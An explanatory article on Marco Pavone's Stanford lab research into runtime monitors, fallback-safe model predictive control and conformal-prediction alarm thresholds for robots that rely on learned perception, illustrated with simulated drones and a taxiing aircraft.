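# Marco Pavone on runtime monitoring and fallback-safe planning for learning-enabled robots

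## Why does a robot that relies on learned models need a monitor and a fallback?

Marco Pavone, an aerospace engineer and associate professor at Stanford, heads Stanford's Autonomous Systems Laboratory and leads research on autonomous vehicles at the chip company NVIDIA. Much of the laboratory's work concerns robots that depend on machine-learned models, including self-driving cars, drones and spacecraft. With Rohan Sinha, Edward Schmerling and others, Pavone has studied what such a robot should do when a learned model becomes unreliable during a task. They propose pairing a runtime monitor with a fallback. The monitor is a program that checks the robot during operation and raises an alarm when a component seems unreliable. The fallback is the plan the robot switches to after an alarm, such as braking or landing.

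A robot needs a monitor and a fallback because of how engineers train its learned models. To train a neural network to find obstacles in camera images, they give it many images with the correct answers and adjust its parameters until its own answers come close. The network usually does well on new images that resemble these examples. On an image unlike them, called an out-of-distribution (OOD) input, its output may be unreliable. The output may also look normal, since networks that classify images often assign high confidence to a wrong answer when the input is unfamiliar.

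*Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC* (Sinha, Schmerling and Pavone, 2023) gives a simulated example. An aircraft taxis down a runway while a network estimates its position from camera images and a controller steers by those estimates. The network's training images all showed clear morning weather. It begins to rain 20 seconds into each of 20 runs. The estimates degrade immediately, and the aircraft leaves the runway in every run.

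An earlier paper, *A System-Level View on Out-of-Distribution Data in Robotics* (Sinha, Sharma and colleagues, 2022, revised 2023), gives the laboratory's general view of the problem. It argues about which problem roboticists ought to be solving, and does not present a new algorithm or a survey. Its main example is an imagined drone that delivers packages in a city. The drone's software is a chain in which a perception system works out where the drone is and what surrounds it, a prediction module estimates how other objects will move, a planner decides what to do, and low-level controllers drive the propellers. Several of these components are learned models, and the engineers cannot anticipate all the trees, power lines and other drones in the city.

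The laboratory's later work uses model predictive control (MPC), in which the robot plans a short way ahead, carries out the first step, and then plans again. Each plan starts from the latest estimate of where the robot is, so a bad estimate from the perception system directly affects the next action.

### A model's error and a robot's failure

Machine-learning researchers mostly study out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs one model at a time, measuring how far a model's accuracy drops on independent test images from unfamiliar settings. Sinha and colleagues hold that a roboticist instead needs to know how well the whole robot performs when it repeatedly acts on the model's outputs. In their view, a model's error matters only if it affects the robot.

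If the drone's obstacle detector misses a distant bird of a breed absent from the training images, probably nothing happens, but if it misses a nearby tree, the drone may crash. Each miss counts as one object in an accuracy figure. The danger also depends on speed, because a fast drone may have no room to swerve after the detector misses an obstacle in a single image.

The example also suggests why a good monitor is hard to build. Many monitors use an anomaly score, which rises as an input looks less familiar. A strange bird on the horizon might well produce a higher score than a fairly ordinary tree, and a monitor that used only the score would then land the drone for the bird and let it fly on towards the tree. Sinha and colleagues therefore call for, but do not supply, measures of uncertainty that account for what the planner and controller will do with a doubtful output, given the robot's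 position and speed.

### Shifted populations and doubtful predictions

Researchers have no agreed definition of what makes data OOD, and Sinha and colleagues separate two ideas that often go by the same name.

One is distribution shift, a difference between the conditions that produced the training data and the conditions in which the robot works. Each training example pairs an input *x*, such as an image, with a correct output *y*, such as the objects in it. The training pairs come from one probability distribution, P_train, and the pairs in use from another, P_test; a shift means that the two differ. They can differ in several ways:

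- In a covariate shift the inputs change, so *p*(*x*) is new, while the right answer for any given input, *p*(*y* | *x*), stays the same. Engineers train the drone's vision on daytime images and the company then flies it at night.
- In a label shift the mix of answers *p*(*y*) changes while *p*(*x* | *y*) does not. A pedestrian detector moves to a country with more pedestrians on the streets.
- In a concept shift the underlying process changes. The drone's actuators slowly wear out, and a learned model of how the drone responds to commands becomes dangerously inaccurate.

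The other idea, called functional uncertainty, concerns whether the robot can rely on a particular model's output for the current image. That output can be unreliable even when there is no distribution shift (P_test equals P_train), because a finite training set holds few examples of rare things and the model may do badly on them.

Distribution shift is a natural way to describe averages, such as how much a model's expected error will rise in a new city. But a monitor on a drone in flight has to judge single predictions, so the laboratory's work on monitors starts from functional uncertainty, which depends on what the robot uses the model for. Engineers can measure this uncertainty by a generic statistical distance between predicted and true probabilities, or by how well the drone lands.

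### From one image to the life of a fleet

Sinha and colleagues sort the open problems into three timescales and pose two research questions for each. The timescales are real-time decisions, whole episodes such as a delivery flight, and the long cycle in which engineers deploy a robot, collect data and retrain it.

They first ask whether a monitor can use information from the entire robot to detect, before a failure occurs, that a decision system built on a learned model will perform poorly. Information from the entire robot matters because the drone carries sensors that the camera network never uses, and a disagreement between those sensors and the network may be the best available clue. The monitor must detect the problem early because an alarm at the moment of impact is useless.

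Pavone and his coauthors argue that engineers generally cannot identify every feature of the environment that affects a learned component, so provable safety guarantees are "virtually unattainable" without restrictive assumptions. Failures blamed on OOD data largely come from conditions that nobody represented at design time, whether in the training data or in simulated tests. If engineers could not have checked for a condition beforehand, they can only check for it while the robot runs. This argument rests on experience, not a theorem, and it also applies to the monitor, which engineers design in advance too. The guarantee that the laboratory later proved for fallback-safe MPC is consistent with this argument because it assumes, among other things, that some sensors stay accurate when the camera network fails.

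Pavone uses the word "provable" modestly. In an interview with Russ Altman for Stanford Engineering's *The future of autonomous vehicles*, he described safety as a constraint. Engineers start with a limit on how often the system may fail, which depends on how severe a failure would be and how often people are exposed to it. They then show that the design stays within that limit, typically by statistical analysis. Within the limit, they try to maximise availability, the share of time the vehicle drives itself. A monitor with a fallback reduces availability somewhat whenever the alarm sounds, so needless alarms matter even if they hurt nobody.

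A drone in the air must keep acting after its monitor raises an alarm, whereas a program that labels photographs can decline to answer. In their paper, Sinha and colleagues call for decision-making that works with a monitor and copes with high uncertainty in the learned model. The drone might land or continue in a degraded but safe mode. Landing can also be dangerous, because a drone with limited sensing could come down on a busy road. Engineers therefore have to design the monitor, controller and fallback jointly, and show that the combination is safe. Sinha and colleagues considered this a much larger task than measuring the uncertainty of one model, and one that few researchers had taken on.

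Inputs within a single flight resemble one another. Engineers typically train a perception model on shuffled images from many trips and many kinds of weather, whereas a single trip usually has one kind of weather. Most statistical methods in machine learning assume independent samples, but successive camera frames are far from independent. If the drone's vision is poor at night, that one weakness can cause ten missed detections in a row. The third question is whether methods can account for this dependence. Engineers would need to know how many consecutive missed detections will cause a crash, and how a monitor can tell a lasting fault from a sporadic error that the drone could tolerate. Sinha and colleagues called it a largely open problem to detect harmful shifts during operation with a guarantee and without assuming independence.

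A robot also causes some of its own distribution shifts, and the fourth question is whether it can avoid them. If engineers collected data on how other aircraft react to a drone flying slowly and cautiously, the resulting model does not cover the situations that arise when the drone flies aggressively. Flying gently where data are scarce reduces the risk. But as the taxiing paper shows, a robot cannot avoid a change in the weather by moving differently. Sinha and colleagues regard a fallback as the only reasonable alternative for such shifts.

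The last two questions in the system-level paper are how to use operational data to make the models more robust and how to choose which data to keep. The choice matters because a small drone can store very little. Saving the recording only after a crash would miss most of the useful data, because crashes are extremely rare even when a robot's learned components often make errors. Sinha has since worked on these questions. In a May 2026 talk announced in Stanford University's *Student Speakers*, he described tracing a robot's successes and failures back to individual training samples so that engineers can curate the data and train a better policy.

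### Where simpler remedies fall short

The laboratory favours retraining models that fail, but retraining comes too late for the flight in progress, and adding new data to the old may not fix the fault. For example, a household robot that has learned to recognise pans partly by the kitchen behind them may fail to recognise one on a sofa, and more pictures of kitchens will not help. Very rare failures may also remain too rare in the data to influence training. In the taxiing simulations, Sinha and colleagues found that certifying the robot's safety in a new setting, with a monitor and a fallback, took orders of magnitude fewer samples than retraining the network would. Their method needs some examples from the new setting, so it suits cases where engineers know that conditions will differ and can run a few trials first, such as when they take an aircraft trained on American runways to Europe.

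Adding an OOD detector is not enough. Some detectors compare an input with the training data, while others combine the outputs of several networks and treat disagreement as a warning. The taxiing paper describes them as heuristics because their scores tend to rise with perception errors but generally come with no formal guarantee. Theorists have also proved that in a number of settings no algorithm can learn to detect OOD inputs reliably from examples. Even with a perfect detector, engineers would have to decide how large an error in the position estimate the robot can tolerate, since these estimates are never exactly right, and that limit depends on the controller.

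The remaining problem is the fallback itself. Earlier systems connected an OOD detector to a backup controller, but according to Sinha and colleagues, their designers either tailored the backup to one application or assumed it was always safe, for instance because a human could take over. If the drone's fallback is to land when in doubt, that is sensible over an empty field, but over a wood or a motorway it creates a new hazard just when the drone can no longer see obstacles. The drone needs a safe landing place within reach before any alarm, so the possibility of an alarm must influence how it flies even when nothing is wrong.

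### Trusting the learned model until an alarm

Control engineers already had a well-developed tool for containing a learned component, called a safety filter. The filter checks each action that a learned controller proposes and, if the action would take the robot out of a set of safe states, changes it as little as possible to keep the robot inside. It relies on a backup policy that uses no learned model. Sinha and colleagues call this a "zero-confidence" view of the learned component because the filter treats every proposed action as one that might be bad.

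The laboratory took the idea of minimal intervention from safety filters but did not assume, as existing filters generally do, that the robot knows its own state or has an estimate of known accuracy. The delivery drone gets obstacle positions from its camera network, so when the network fails, a filter loses the information it needs. The drone cannot distrust the network from the start, because it needs the network to get around obstacles and do its job. Sinha, Schmerling and Pavone therefore treat learned components as generally reliable. The controller uses the components' estimates, allowing for ordinary errors, until the monitor raises an alarm. It then switches to a fallback that does not need them, such as landing in a field, after which the drone no longer has to detect obstacles.

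A safety filter with good state information corrects a dangerous action whether or not anyone has noticed that the learned controller is malfunctioning, but the laboratory's scheme has no special defence against a failure that raises no alarm. This trade-off seems reasonable for a robot that cannot work without learned perception, since the alternative is usually not to fly, but it makes safety depend heavily on the alarm.

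Pavone has also argued for monitors in his talks. In the slides for a September 2022 talk, *Open Research Challenges in Vehicle Autonomy* (Pavone, 2022), he wrote that neural networks "are only as good as their datasets" and that "run-time monitors are key to build high-confidence ML systems". A year later, in the abstract for his talk *Building Trust in AI for Autonomous Vehicles*, he listed run-time monitoring as one of three directions, with an emphasis on monitors that use large language models. The current page of his NVIDIA group, *Autonomous Systems and Physical AI Research (ASPIRE) Group*, still includes run-time guardrails and online monitoring in the group's programme.

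Meanwhile, robots have come to rely more on learned models. A foundation model is a large model trained on broad data, such as a language model or a vision-language model, which handles images and text together. In the Stanford interview, Pavone compared its value to the eighteen or twenty years of experience a person brings to a first driving lesson, because it may help a car reason about an event that its own driving data never contained. Some developers now train one such model end to end, from camera images to driving decisions. In NVIDIA's March 2025 announcement, *NVIDIA Launches NVIDIA Halos, a Full-Stack, Comprehensive Safety System for Autonomous Vehicles*, Kani quoted Pavone as warning that end-to-end systems "preclude traditional compositional design and verification", the practice of checking each part separately and then the assembly.

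Kim, Chen and colleagues (2026) argue in *Modular Safety Guardrails Are Necessary for Foundation-Model-Enabled Robots in the Real World* that robots need separate layers for monitoring and intervention. Some researchers prefer to train safe behaviour into the model itself, but the paper argues that this improves typical behaviour and leaves nothing to stop an unsafe action when the model fails in an unfamiliar situation. This view is close to the Stanford position, though it comes from a position paper that reports no experiment to settle the matter. The paper also acknowledges that physical safety filters cannot tell that handing someone a knife may be dangerous in context, and that the learned monitors that might recognise such a danger also lose accuracy under distribution shift.

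## How does fallback-safe MPC keep an escape route open?

Fallback-safe MPC, the control method in the 2023 taxiing paper, makes a robot plan both its task and a fallback at every step. The task plan relies on learned perception, and the fallback plan does not. The robot takes only steps that leave it able to carry out the fallback.

### What the robot knows

The robot's state *x* is the list of numbers that describes its condition. For a drone these are its position, its tilt and how fast each is changing. If the drone is in state *x*ₜ at step *t* and the controller issues the command *u*ₜ, the next state is

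*x*ₜ₊₁ = *f*(*x*ₜ, *u*ₜ, *w*ₜ),

where *f* is a known model of the drone's motion and *w* is a disturbance such as wind. The controller cannot predict *w*, but it knows a bounded set that *w* never leaves. Engineers also specify which states are acceptable (the drone must stay above ground) and which commands are possible (the motors have a maximum thrust). A safe run satisfies both kinds of constraint from start to finish.

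The controller receives the perception system's estimate of *x*, written x̂, rather than *x* itself. Sinha and colleagues assume nothing about how inaccurate this estimate may become on an OOD input. The controller also receives the fallback measurement *y* = *g*(*x*), the sensor information that stays accurate when learned perception fails. In their drone simulations, *y* contains the tilt and the speeds but not the position. The method is meant for robots that cannot determine their full state from *y*, since other robots would not need learned perception.

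The perception error is *e* = *x* − x̂, and engineers choose a set *E* of errors that the controller must tolerate. A perception fault occurs when *e* falls outside *E*. For the simulated drone, *E* allows the position estimate to be wrong by up to 5 centimetres in each direction.

The controller has to stay safe under every error in *E*, so a larger set makes the drone keep further from obstacles in normal flight. A smaller set lets the drone fly closer to them, but more of its everyday errors then count as faults, so it abandons the task more often. Sinha and colleagues advise making *E* at least large enough to contain the errors that occur in reasonable conditions, and leave any further increase to the designer.

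### Somewhere safe to stay

A drone that has lost its position estimate cannot, in general, go on avoiding obstacles. There are usually some states, though, in which it can stay safe without knowing where it is. The paper calls a set of such states a recovery set, X_R. Each recovery set comes with a recovery policy π_R, a rule that chooses commands from *y* alone. The defining condition is that if *x* is in X_R, then

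*f*(*x*, π_R(*g*(*x*)), *w*) is also in X_R

for every possible disturbance *w*. Control engineers call a set with this property robustly invariant. The simplest example is a drone on the ground with its motors off, where the recovery policy is to keep sending a command of zero.

Older methods for controlling a robot from imperfect measurements bound the estimation error and keep the robot that far from danger. They fail when the error has no bound, as with a neural network that processes camera images in unfamiliar weather. The recovery policy avoids this problem because it does not use the estimate. Engineers can design such a policy by hand and check the invariance condition before the robot sets out, or use existing algorithms to compute the invariant set.

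### Two plans that begin alike

The drone also has to be able to get to the recovery set without its camera. At every step the controller therefore solves an optimisation problem for two sequences, each *T* + 1 steps long. The nominal sequence pursues the task and may use x̂. The fallback sequence consists of rules that compute each command from *y*. The pair must meet four conditions:

- Every state that the drone could reach under the fallback satisfies the safety constraints.
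- Every command that the fallback could issue is within the motors' limits.
- After *T* + 1 steps of the fallback, every state that the drone could have reached lies in the recovery set.
- Both sequences start with the same command.

The controller computes the set of states the drone could reach at each step, starting from x̂ and allowing for every error in *E* and every disturbance along the way. The constraints must hold throughout each of these reachable sets. Among the pairs of nominal and fallback plans that meet this requirement, the controller picks the one whose nominal plan does best at the task. It ignores the fallback's efficiency, so the fallback can be slow or wasteful as long as it is safe, and the nominal plan changes only as much as needed to keep a fallback available.

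The fourth condition makes an old plan usable after an alarm. Suppose the drone computes both plans at step *t* and carries out their shared first command, and the alarm sounds at step *t* + 1. The new estimate may be worthless, so the controller cannot safely plan from it. But the drone has already carried out the first command of the fallback stored at step *t*, so it must be in one of the states that fallback allowed for, and it can continue with the second command. If the two plans had started differently, the drone might be in a state the stored fallback did not cover.

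Errors in the network's output after the alarm don't change the drone's path, because the fallback needed only one good estimate, at step *t*, and its commands from then on depend only on *y*. The calculation can therefore treat the later errors as zero, which *E* always permits, so the reachable sets computed at step *t* remain valid.

The complete procedure, Algorithm 1 in the paper, has three phases:

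1. Before any alarm, the controller solves the problem at each step, issues the shared first command and stores the fallback.
2. If the monitor raises an alarm at step *t*_fail, the controller stops using x̂ and carries out the remaining *T* steps of the fallback it stored at step *t*_fail − 1.
3. From step *t*_fail + *T* onwards the robot is in the recovery set, and the controller applies the recovery policy.

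In the drone simulations *T* is 10 and a step lasts 0.15 seconds, so the second phase takes 1.5 seconds.

Alsterda, Brown and Gerdes had already planned two futures with a common first command in *Contingency Model Predictive Control for Automated Vehicles* (2019), to prepare a car for ice. They tested an automated Volkswagen GTI on a left turn on polished ice. With an ordinary controller, the car followed the centre of the lane, lost its grip and slid off the road. With the contingency controller, it took a wider line beforehand and drifted only 20 centimetres over the edge. Planning twice raised the average computing time from 4.5 to 11 milliseconds, an acceptable increase. That car could lose friction, but its position was always known. The 2023 paper adds a backup plan that works after the robot has lost part of its state estimate, and it allows for perception errors even in normal operation.

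### Why a solution always exists

A controller of this kind could still steer into a dead end, where the plan it holds is good but the next optimisation problem has no solution. Theorem 1 rules this out before an alarm, and it also covers what happens afterwards. Besides the motion model, the bound on disturbances and the exact measurement *y*, it requires the following:

- The recovery set stays invariant when the controller works from estimates. If x̂ is in X_R, then one step of the recovery policy must keep the true state in X_R, and the next estimate too, for all tolerated errors and disturbances.
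- The recovery policy is among the rules that the optimiser may use in a fallback.
- The optimisation problem has a solution at the first step, and the monitor raises no alarm at that step.
- No perception fault occurs before the alarm. An alarm at the same step as the first fault is soon enough.

Under these conditions, the problem has a solution at every step before the alarm, and the robot satisfies its constraints both before and after it. The theorem is deterministic. Probability enters only because the monitor may miss a fault, and calibration is meant to limit that chance. False alarms do not affect the theorem, since a robot that falls back needlessly is still safe.

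The proof is by induction. Suppose the controller found a fallback at step *t*. At step *t* + 1 it can build another by deleting the first command, which the robot has carried out, and appending the recovery policy. The old plan allowed for the new estimate, so each new reachable set fits inside an old one that satisfied the constraints. The old fallback ended in the recovery set, and one more step under the recovery policy keeps the robot there. The nominal plan can start with any permitted command, so it can copy the first command of the new fallback. At least one solution therefore exists at step *t* + 1, though the optimiser will often find a better one. When the alarm comes, the fallback from the previous step takes the robot to the recovery set, and the recovery policy keeps it there.

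### Computing the reachable sets

How exactly a computer can solve the problem depends on the robot. For a robot with linear dynamics, *x*ₜ₊₁ = *Ax*ₜ + *Bu*ₜ + *w*ₜ and *y*ₜ = *Cx*ₜ, the paper uses a standard technique called tube MPC. The controller plans one central fallback path and corrects deviations from it with a fixed gain *K* applied to *y*. The possible deviations of the estimate from the central path after *k* steps form a set *F*ₖ. It starts as the single point zero and grows by the rule

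*F*ₖ₊₁ = (*A* + *BKC*)*F*ₖ ⊕ (*A* + *BKC*)*E* ⊕ *W* ⊕ *E*,

where *W* is the set of disturbances and ⊕ means adding every element of one set to every element of the other. None of this depends on where the robot is, so engineers can compute the sets in advance and shrink the constraints by the matching margins. With a quadratic cost, the remaining problem is a convex quadratic program, a type that computers solve quickly and reliably.

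Under this rule, a larger error set *E* also widens the tube. In the drone simulations, wind can push the drone sideways by 5 centimetres a step, and *E* enters the rule twice, adding 5 centimetres each time. The gain cannot correct sideways drift because *y* does not include position, so the tube widens by at least 15 centimetres on each side at every step, or 1.65 metres over the 11 steps of a plan. If *E* were twice as large, the tube would widen by at least 2.75 metres on each side over the same plan.

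For nonlinear robots, the exact sets are generally too hard to compute. The paper's alternative is to sample disturbance and error sequences and require the fallback to satisfy the constraints along each sampled path. The planner then looks for a locally optimal plan by solving a series of convex approximations. Theorem 1 does not strictly apply to this version because a finite sample can miss the worst case.

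### Two simulated drone flights

Sinha and colleagues tested the linear form of the controller on a simulated quadrotor that moves in a vertical plane. In normal flight, the quadrotor's vision system estimates its position to within the 5 centimetres that *E* allows. After a fault, the position estimate is a random number between −10 and 10 metres. Both tests give the controller a perfect monitor, which raises an alarm exactly when the error leaves *E*. This is possible only in simulation, because the monitor has to know the true position.

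In the first test, the drone tried to land at a target by sight, and its vision failed after 1.5 seconds. The recovery set is every state at least 2 metres above the ground, and the recovery policy holds the drone level and climbs gently. The drone can therefore descend only where it can still climb back above 2 metres within 11 steps. When vision failed, it broke off the landing and flew away. A comparison controller, which planned a single path and assumed that errors would stay within *E*, crashed. The recovery set is safe here because the ground is the only hazard in the simulation. A blind climb would be a poor fallback under a bridge, so engineers would have to include the bridge in the constraints.

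The second test resembles the delivery drone's problem in a city. The drone must reach a point in the air on the far side of a road 2 metres wide while staying inside a box 20 metres wide and 4 metres high. Without vision it cannot avoid the sides of the box, so its fallback is to land. It may land on either side of the road but not on it, which gives two separate recovery sets. At each step the controller solves one optimisation problem for each landing area and, of the solutions it finds, uses the one with the lowest objective value.

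The drone at first kept the near side within reach. As Sinha and colleagues describe on their project page, it slowed and descended until it could cross safely, and only then switched to the landing area on the far side. The comparison controller flew the nominal plan without preparing a fallback. When vision failed, it tried to compute one from the last good estimate, but by then no safe landing was within reach, and the drone came down on the road. This comparison is more informative than the landing test's, because the comparison controller did try to fall back and failed only because it had not prepared earlier. Each test covers a chosen scenario, so neither measures how often the method would succeed over many varied flights.

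The road crossing also violates one of the theorem's conditions, as the paper acknowledges in a footnote. A drone that has landed just beyond the edge of the road is safe and will stay put, but its estimated position may be a few centimetres onto the road. The estimate can therefore leave the recovery set while the drone remains in it. The last step of the induction then fails, and the controller might find no solution at some later time step.

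When the controller cannot find a solution, it treats this as an alarm, and the drone carries out the fallback from the previous step, which is still valid. The idea comes from *Learning-based Model Predictive Control for Safe Exploration* (Koller, Berkenkamp and colleagues, 2018), whose controller also follows its old plan when it cannot find a new one. This preserves safety, but it could make a drone land when nothing is wrong with its camera. Sinha and colleagues report that the problem did not arise in their simulations.

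### What the guarantee assumes

Theorem 1 holds for the model of the robot, which a real drone matches only approximately. The simulated quadrotor's planner, for example, uses a linear approximation that is accurate near hovering flight. Engineers can widen the set of disturbances to cover such differences, but the drone will then fly more cautiously. The guarantee no longer holds if a gust exceeds the bound, which is worrying because a storm that obscures the camera's view may well bring the strongest gusts too.

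The assumption about *y* seems harder to meet. The paper requires *y* = *g*(*x*) to hold exactly at all times. It gives an inertial sensor as an example, but such a sensor obtains speed by adding up accelerations, so small errors accumulate. These errors may not matter much over a fallback of 1.5 seconds. Widening the reachable sets further could probably account for a small bounded error in *y*, though the theorem as stated does not include this.

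Engineers must also find the recovery set beforehand, and the robot must always be able to reach it within *T* + 1 steps. A drone that must be able to land within 1.65 seconds cannot cross a wide lake. Planning further ahead would help, but the reachable sets grow with every step. Koller and colleagues found a similar limit with a controller that was still learning how a simulated pendulum moves. The controller explored best when it planned four steps ahead, and at five the accumulated uncertainty made it too cautious.

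Later work from the laboratory keeps the recovery sets but lets a robot use them more flexibly. In *Real-Time Anomaly Detection and Reactive Planning with Large Language Models*, Sinha, Elhafsi and colleagues (2024) keep several recovery plans feasible while a slow language model selects one. In *Real-Time Out-of-Distribution Failure Prevention via Multi-Modal Reasoning*, Ganai, Sinha and colleagues (2025) call fixed fallback sets inadequate for open environments and generate fallback destinations during operation, though they too assume known dynamics.

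Finally, Algorithm 1 cannot return to normal operation after an alarm. The drone lands and stays landed, even if the camera recovers a second later or the alarm was false. Koller and colleagues' controller, by contrast, resumes normal planning as soon as it finds a new solution. It can do so because its state is always known, whereas a drone whose vision is in doubt would first need grounds for trusting its estimates again. Sinha and colleagues leave the return to normal operation to future work and suggest that it will need a more complex statistical analysis of the monitor.

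## How reliable is the alarm when conditions change?

Theorem 1 guarantees the robot's safety only if the alarm sounds no later than the first perception fault. The simulated drones met this condition because their monitor knew the true position. A real monitor has only an anomaly score, and engineers must decide how high the score may go before the robot abandons its task. Sinha and colleagues set that threshold with conformal prediction, a method that ranks past examples to bound an error rate without assuming a particular form for the data's distribution.

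### Setting a threshold from past faults

Suppose engineers have recorded the anomaly scores of *n* faults, and another fault occurs. If conditions have not changed, the new score is equally likely to take any of the *n* + 1 places in the combined ranking. This holds for any distribution of scores, provided only that the old and new examples are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally probable. Independent draws from one distribution are always exchangeable.

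*Sample-Efficient Safety Assurances using Conformal Prediction* (Luo, Zhao and colleagues, 2021), which Pavone co-authored, uses this fact to tune warning systems. In its main example, a car warns its driver when another vehicle is about to come too close. A model predicts how close the vehicle will come, and the system compares this prediction with those made before past dangerous encounters. It warns the driver unless the new prediction looks safer than nearly all of them. A poor prediction model does not weaken the bound on missed dangers, but it causes more false alarms.

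That method certifies one prediction at a time, but a robot's monitor checks the score at every step. Successive camera frames are similar, so a hundred bad frames from one run are not a hundred independent examples. Sinha and colleagues avoid this problem by using only the first fault in each run. First faults from independent runs are independent of one another, and Theorem 1 requires an alarm by the time of the first fault.

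Their procedure, Algorithm 2, works as follows:

1. Engineers record a set of independent calibration runs in which they know the robot's true state.
2. For each run with a fault, they keep the anomaly score at the first step where the perception error leaves *E*. These scores form the set *A*, and |*A*| is their number.
3. At each step of a new run, the monitor counts how many scores in *A* exceed the current score. It adds 1 to the count and divides by |*A*| + 1 to get a number *q*.
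4. The monitor raises an alarm if *q* ≤ 1 − δ, where δ is a setting that the engineers choose.

If the current score equals some of the recorded ones, the monitor breaks the tie at random. Lemma 2 in the paper then bounds the probability of a missed fault, given that a fault occurs, by

δ + 1/(|*A*| + 1) + TV(*P*, *P*′).

The second term arises because ranks are whole numbers. In the third, *P* is the distribution of faults in the calibration runs, and *P*′ is the distribution of faults that occur when the monitor is in use. TV is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same event. It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they do not overlap.

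For example, suppose engineers have 49 calibration faults, want to miss at most 10% of faults, and expect no change in conditions. The second term is 1/50, or 0.02, so they set δ = 0.08. The alarm sounds when *q* is at most 0.92, so at most 45 of the 49 recorded scores can exceed the new one. The alarm misses a fault only if 46, 47, 48 or all 49 recorded scores exceed the fault's score. Those are 4 of 50 equally likely ranks, so the chance of a miss is 8%.

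The threshold in this example is the fourth-lowest fault score. Whether ordinary images also score that high depends on the quality of the anomaly score. If the score were unrelated to perception errors, most ordinary images would exceed the threshold and the robot would stop almost at once. Lemma 2 would still hold, because it does not limit false alarms.

### How many faults the method needs

If the engineers' risk limit is no larger than 1/(|*A*| + 1), no positive δ is small enough, and the monitor can meet the limit only by always raising an alarm. A 10% limit therefore requires more than 9 recorded faults, and a 1% limit more than 99. Recording enough faults is very difficult when they are rare. If a fault occurs in one run in a thousand, engineers need about 100,000 runs to record 100. They could provoke faults deliberately, for instance by testing only in heavy rain, but those faults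 may differ from the ones that occur in service, which would increase the third term of the bound.

Luo and colleagues prove that any alarm that relies only on the ranking of scores, and assumes nothing about their distribution, must have a false alarm rate of at least 1 − (|*A*| + 1)*r*, where |*A*| is the number of recorded faults and *r* is the risk limit. With 49 recorded faults and a 1% limit, the false alarm rate is at least 50%. In their experience, about 30 faults are enough for a useful alarm at a 5% limit. The conventional statistical bound they use for comparison would require about 600 faults to establish a 5% limit with 95% confidence.

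The method needs fewer examples partly because its guarantee is weaker. The 8% in the example is an average over all the sets of 49 faults that engineers might have recorded. About one set in four would produce a threshold that misses more than 10% of faults in the long run, while others would miss fewer than 8%.

Misses may also come in clusters. Luo and colleagues note that this hardly matters to an individual driver, who will rarely face more than one dangerous encounter, but a company with a large fleet could have many failures at once. They found little correlation between failures in two sets of real driving data. Failures might be more correlated among aircraft that taxi through the same storm using the same perception network.

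### Which changes the guarantee covers

Theorem 2 extends the bound from the alarm to the whole robot. If the planning problem has a solution at the first step and the monitor raises no alarm there, the robot satisfies all its constraints until the end of the run with probability at least

1 − δ − 1/(|*A*| + 1) − TV(*P*, *P*′).

The proof combines Theorem 1, which shows that the robot stays safe unless the monitor misses a fault, with Lemma 2, which limits the chance of a miss. The bound is conservative because it applies the miss rate to every run, including those without a fault. If only a third of runs had a fault, a 10% miss rate would endanger at most about 3% of runs.

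By Corollary 1, the last term disappears if the mix of environments is the same in calibration and in use, and if the calibration runs use the fallback-safe controller. A different controller might take the robot to different places and produce different faults. During calibration, a supervisor that knows the true perception error triggers the fallback at the first fault, so these runs are also safe. Under these conditions, the robot satisfies its constraints in a new run with probability at least 1 − δ − 1/(|*A*| + 1).

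The corollary treats *P* and *P*′ as identical under these conditions, which is not strictly right. The monitor will have stopped some runs before their first fault, so the remaining faults may tend to have lower scores. The safety bound still holds because a run that the monitor stops early is safe.

The guarantee therefore still holds when training and use differ greatly. Engineers can train an aircraft's network on clear mornings and operate it in rain and snow, as long as the calibration runs include rain and snow in the same proportions as in operation. A change after calibration is more serious. Suppose the aircraft meets freezing fog, which no calibration run contained, and the fog causes network errors without raising the anomaly score much. If the total variation distance were 0.3, a 10% bound on missed faults would become 40%, and at a distance close to 1 the bound would be worthless.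 The monitor might still work well, but the engineers would have no proof of it.

Sinha and colleagues acknowledge that the distance cannot be tightly bounded without further assumptions. Measuring it would require faults sampled from the new conditions, which the engineers do not have. *Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction* (2025), from another group, includes a similar theorem on how its guarantee weakens when conditions change between data collection and deployment.

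*Conformalized Signal Temporal Logic Inference under Covariate Shift* (2026) assumes that the change is a covariate shift, meaning that it affects only the inputs, and gives more weight to the calibration examples that resemble the new conditions. Reweighting would help little in the freezing fog, since no calibration example resembles it.

### Taxiing through bad weather

Sinha and colleagues tested the complete method on the taxiing aircraft in X-Plane 11, a photorealistic flight simulator. The aircraft had to stay within 6 metres of the runway's centre line. A network trained on 40,000 images from clear mornings estimated the aircraft's heading and its distance from that line. The fallback was to brake to a stop using measurements of the aircraft's speed, which the simulated sensors always reported correctly.

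Every run began in clear weather. In about a third of them, visibility started to worsen after 13 to 19 seconds because of darkness, rain, snow, motion blur or image noise. The loss of visibility ranged from slight to almost complete. An error of more than 7 degrees in heading or 1.3 metres in position counted as a perception fault.

The anomaly score was the reconstruction error of an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into a few numbers (64 in this case) and tries to reconstruct the image from them. Sinha and colleagues trained it on images from the same clear mornings, so it reconstructed familiar images well and unfamiliar ones badly.

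The experiment used 100 runs for calibration and 900 for testing. The rate of missed faults stayed below the bound at every setting tested, and the false alarm rate was near zero for risk limits as low as 5%. At a 10% limit, no aircraft left the runway. Over 80% of the runs that the monitor stopped would otherwise have ended in failure.

These results are good for so few calibration runs, but each run contains many images, so comparing 100 runs with 40,000 training images exaggerates the saving in data. If faults occurred only in bad weather, the 100 runs would have supplied at most about 33 faults, too few for a 1% limit. The experiment was a simulation that drew calibration and test runs from the same mix of weather. It confirms that the method works under the conditions of Corollary 1 but does not test what happens when the weather changes after calibration.

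### Unnecessary stops

Up to a fifth of the stops in the taxiing experiment were unnecessary because the aircraft would have stayed on the runway anyway. Sinha and colleagues attribute such stops to an imperfect anomaly score. But there were almost no false alarms at this setting, so most of the unnecessary stops probably followed real perception faults that would not have taken the aircraft off the runway. A better anomaly score would not prevent those stops. The monitor would have to determine whether an error matters for what the robot is about to do.

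*Safety Monitoring for Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems in Out-of-Distribution Scenarios* (Lin, Dutta and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the difference with a simulated cart that balances a pole. Changing the pole's mass made the cart's movements unlike those in training, but the learned controller still kept the pole upright on average. An alarm based on unfamiliarity would have interrupted the controller unnecessarily.

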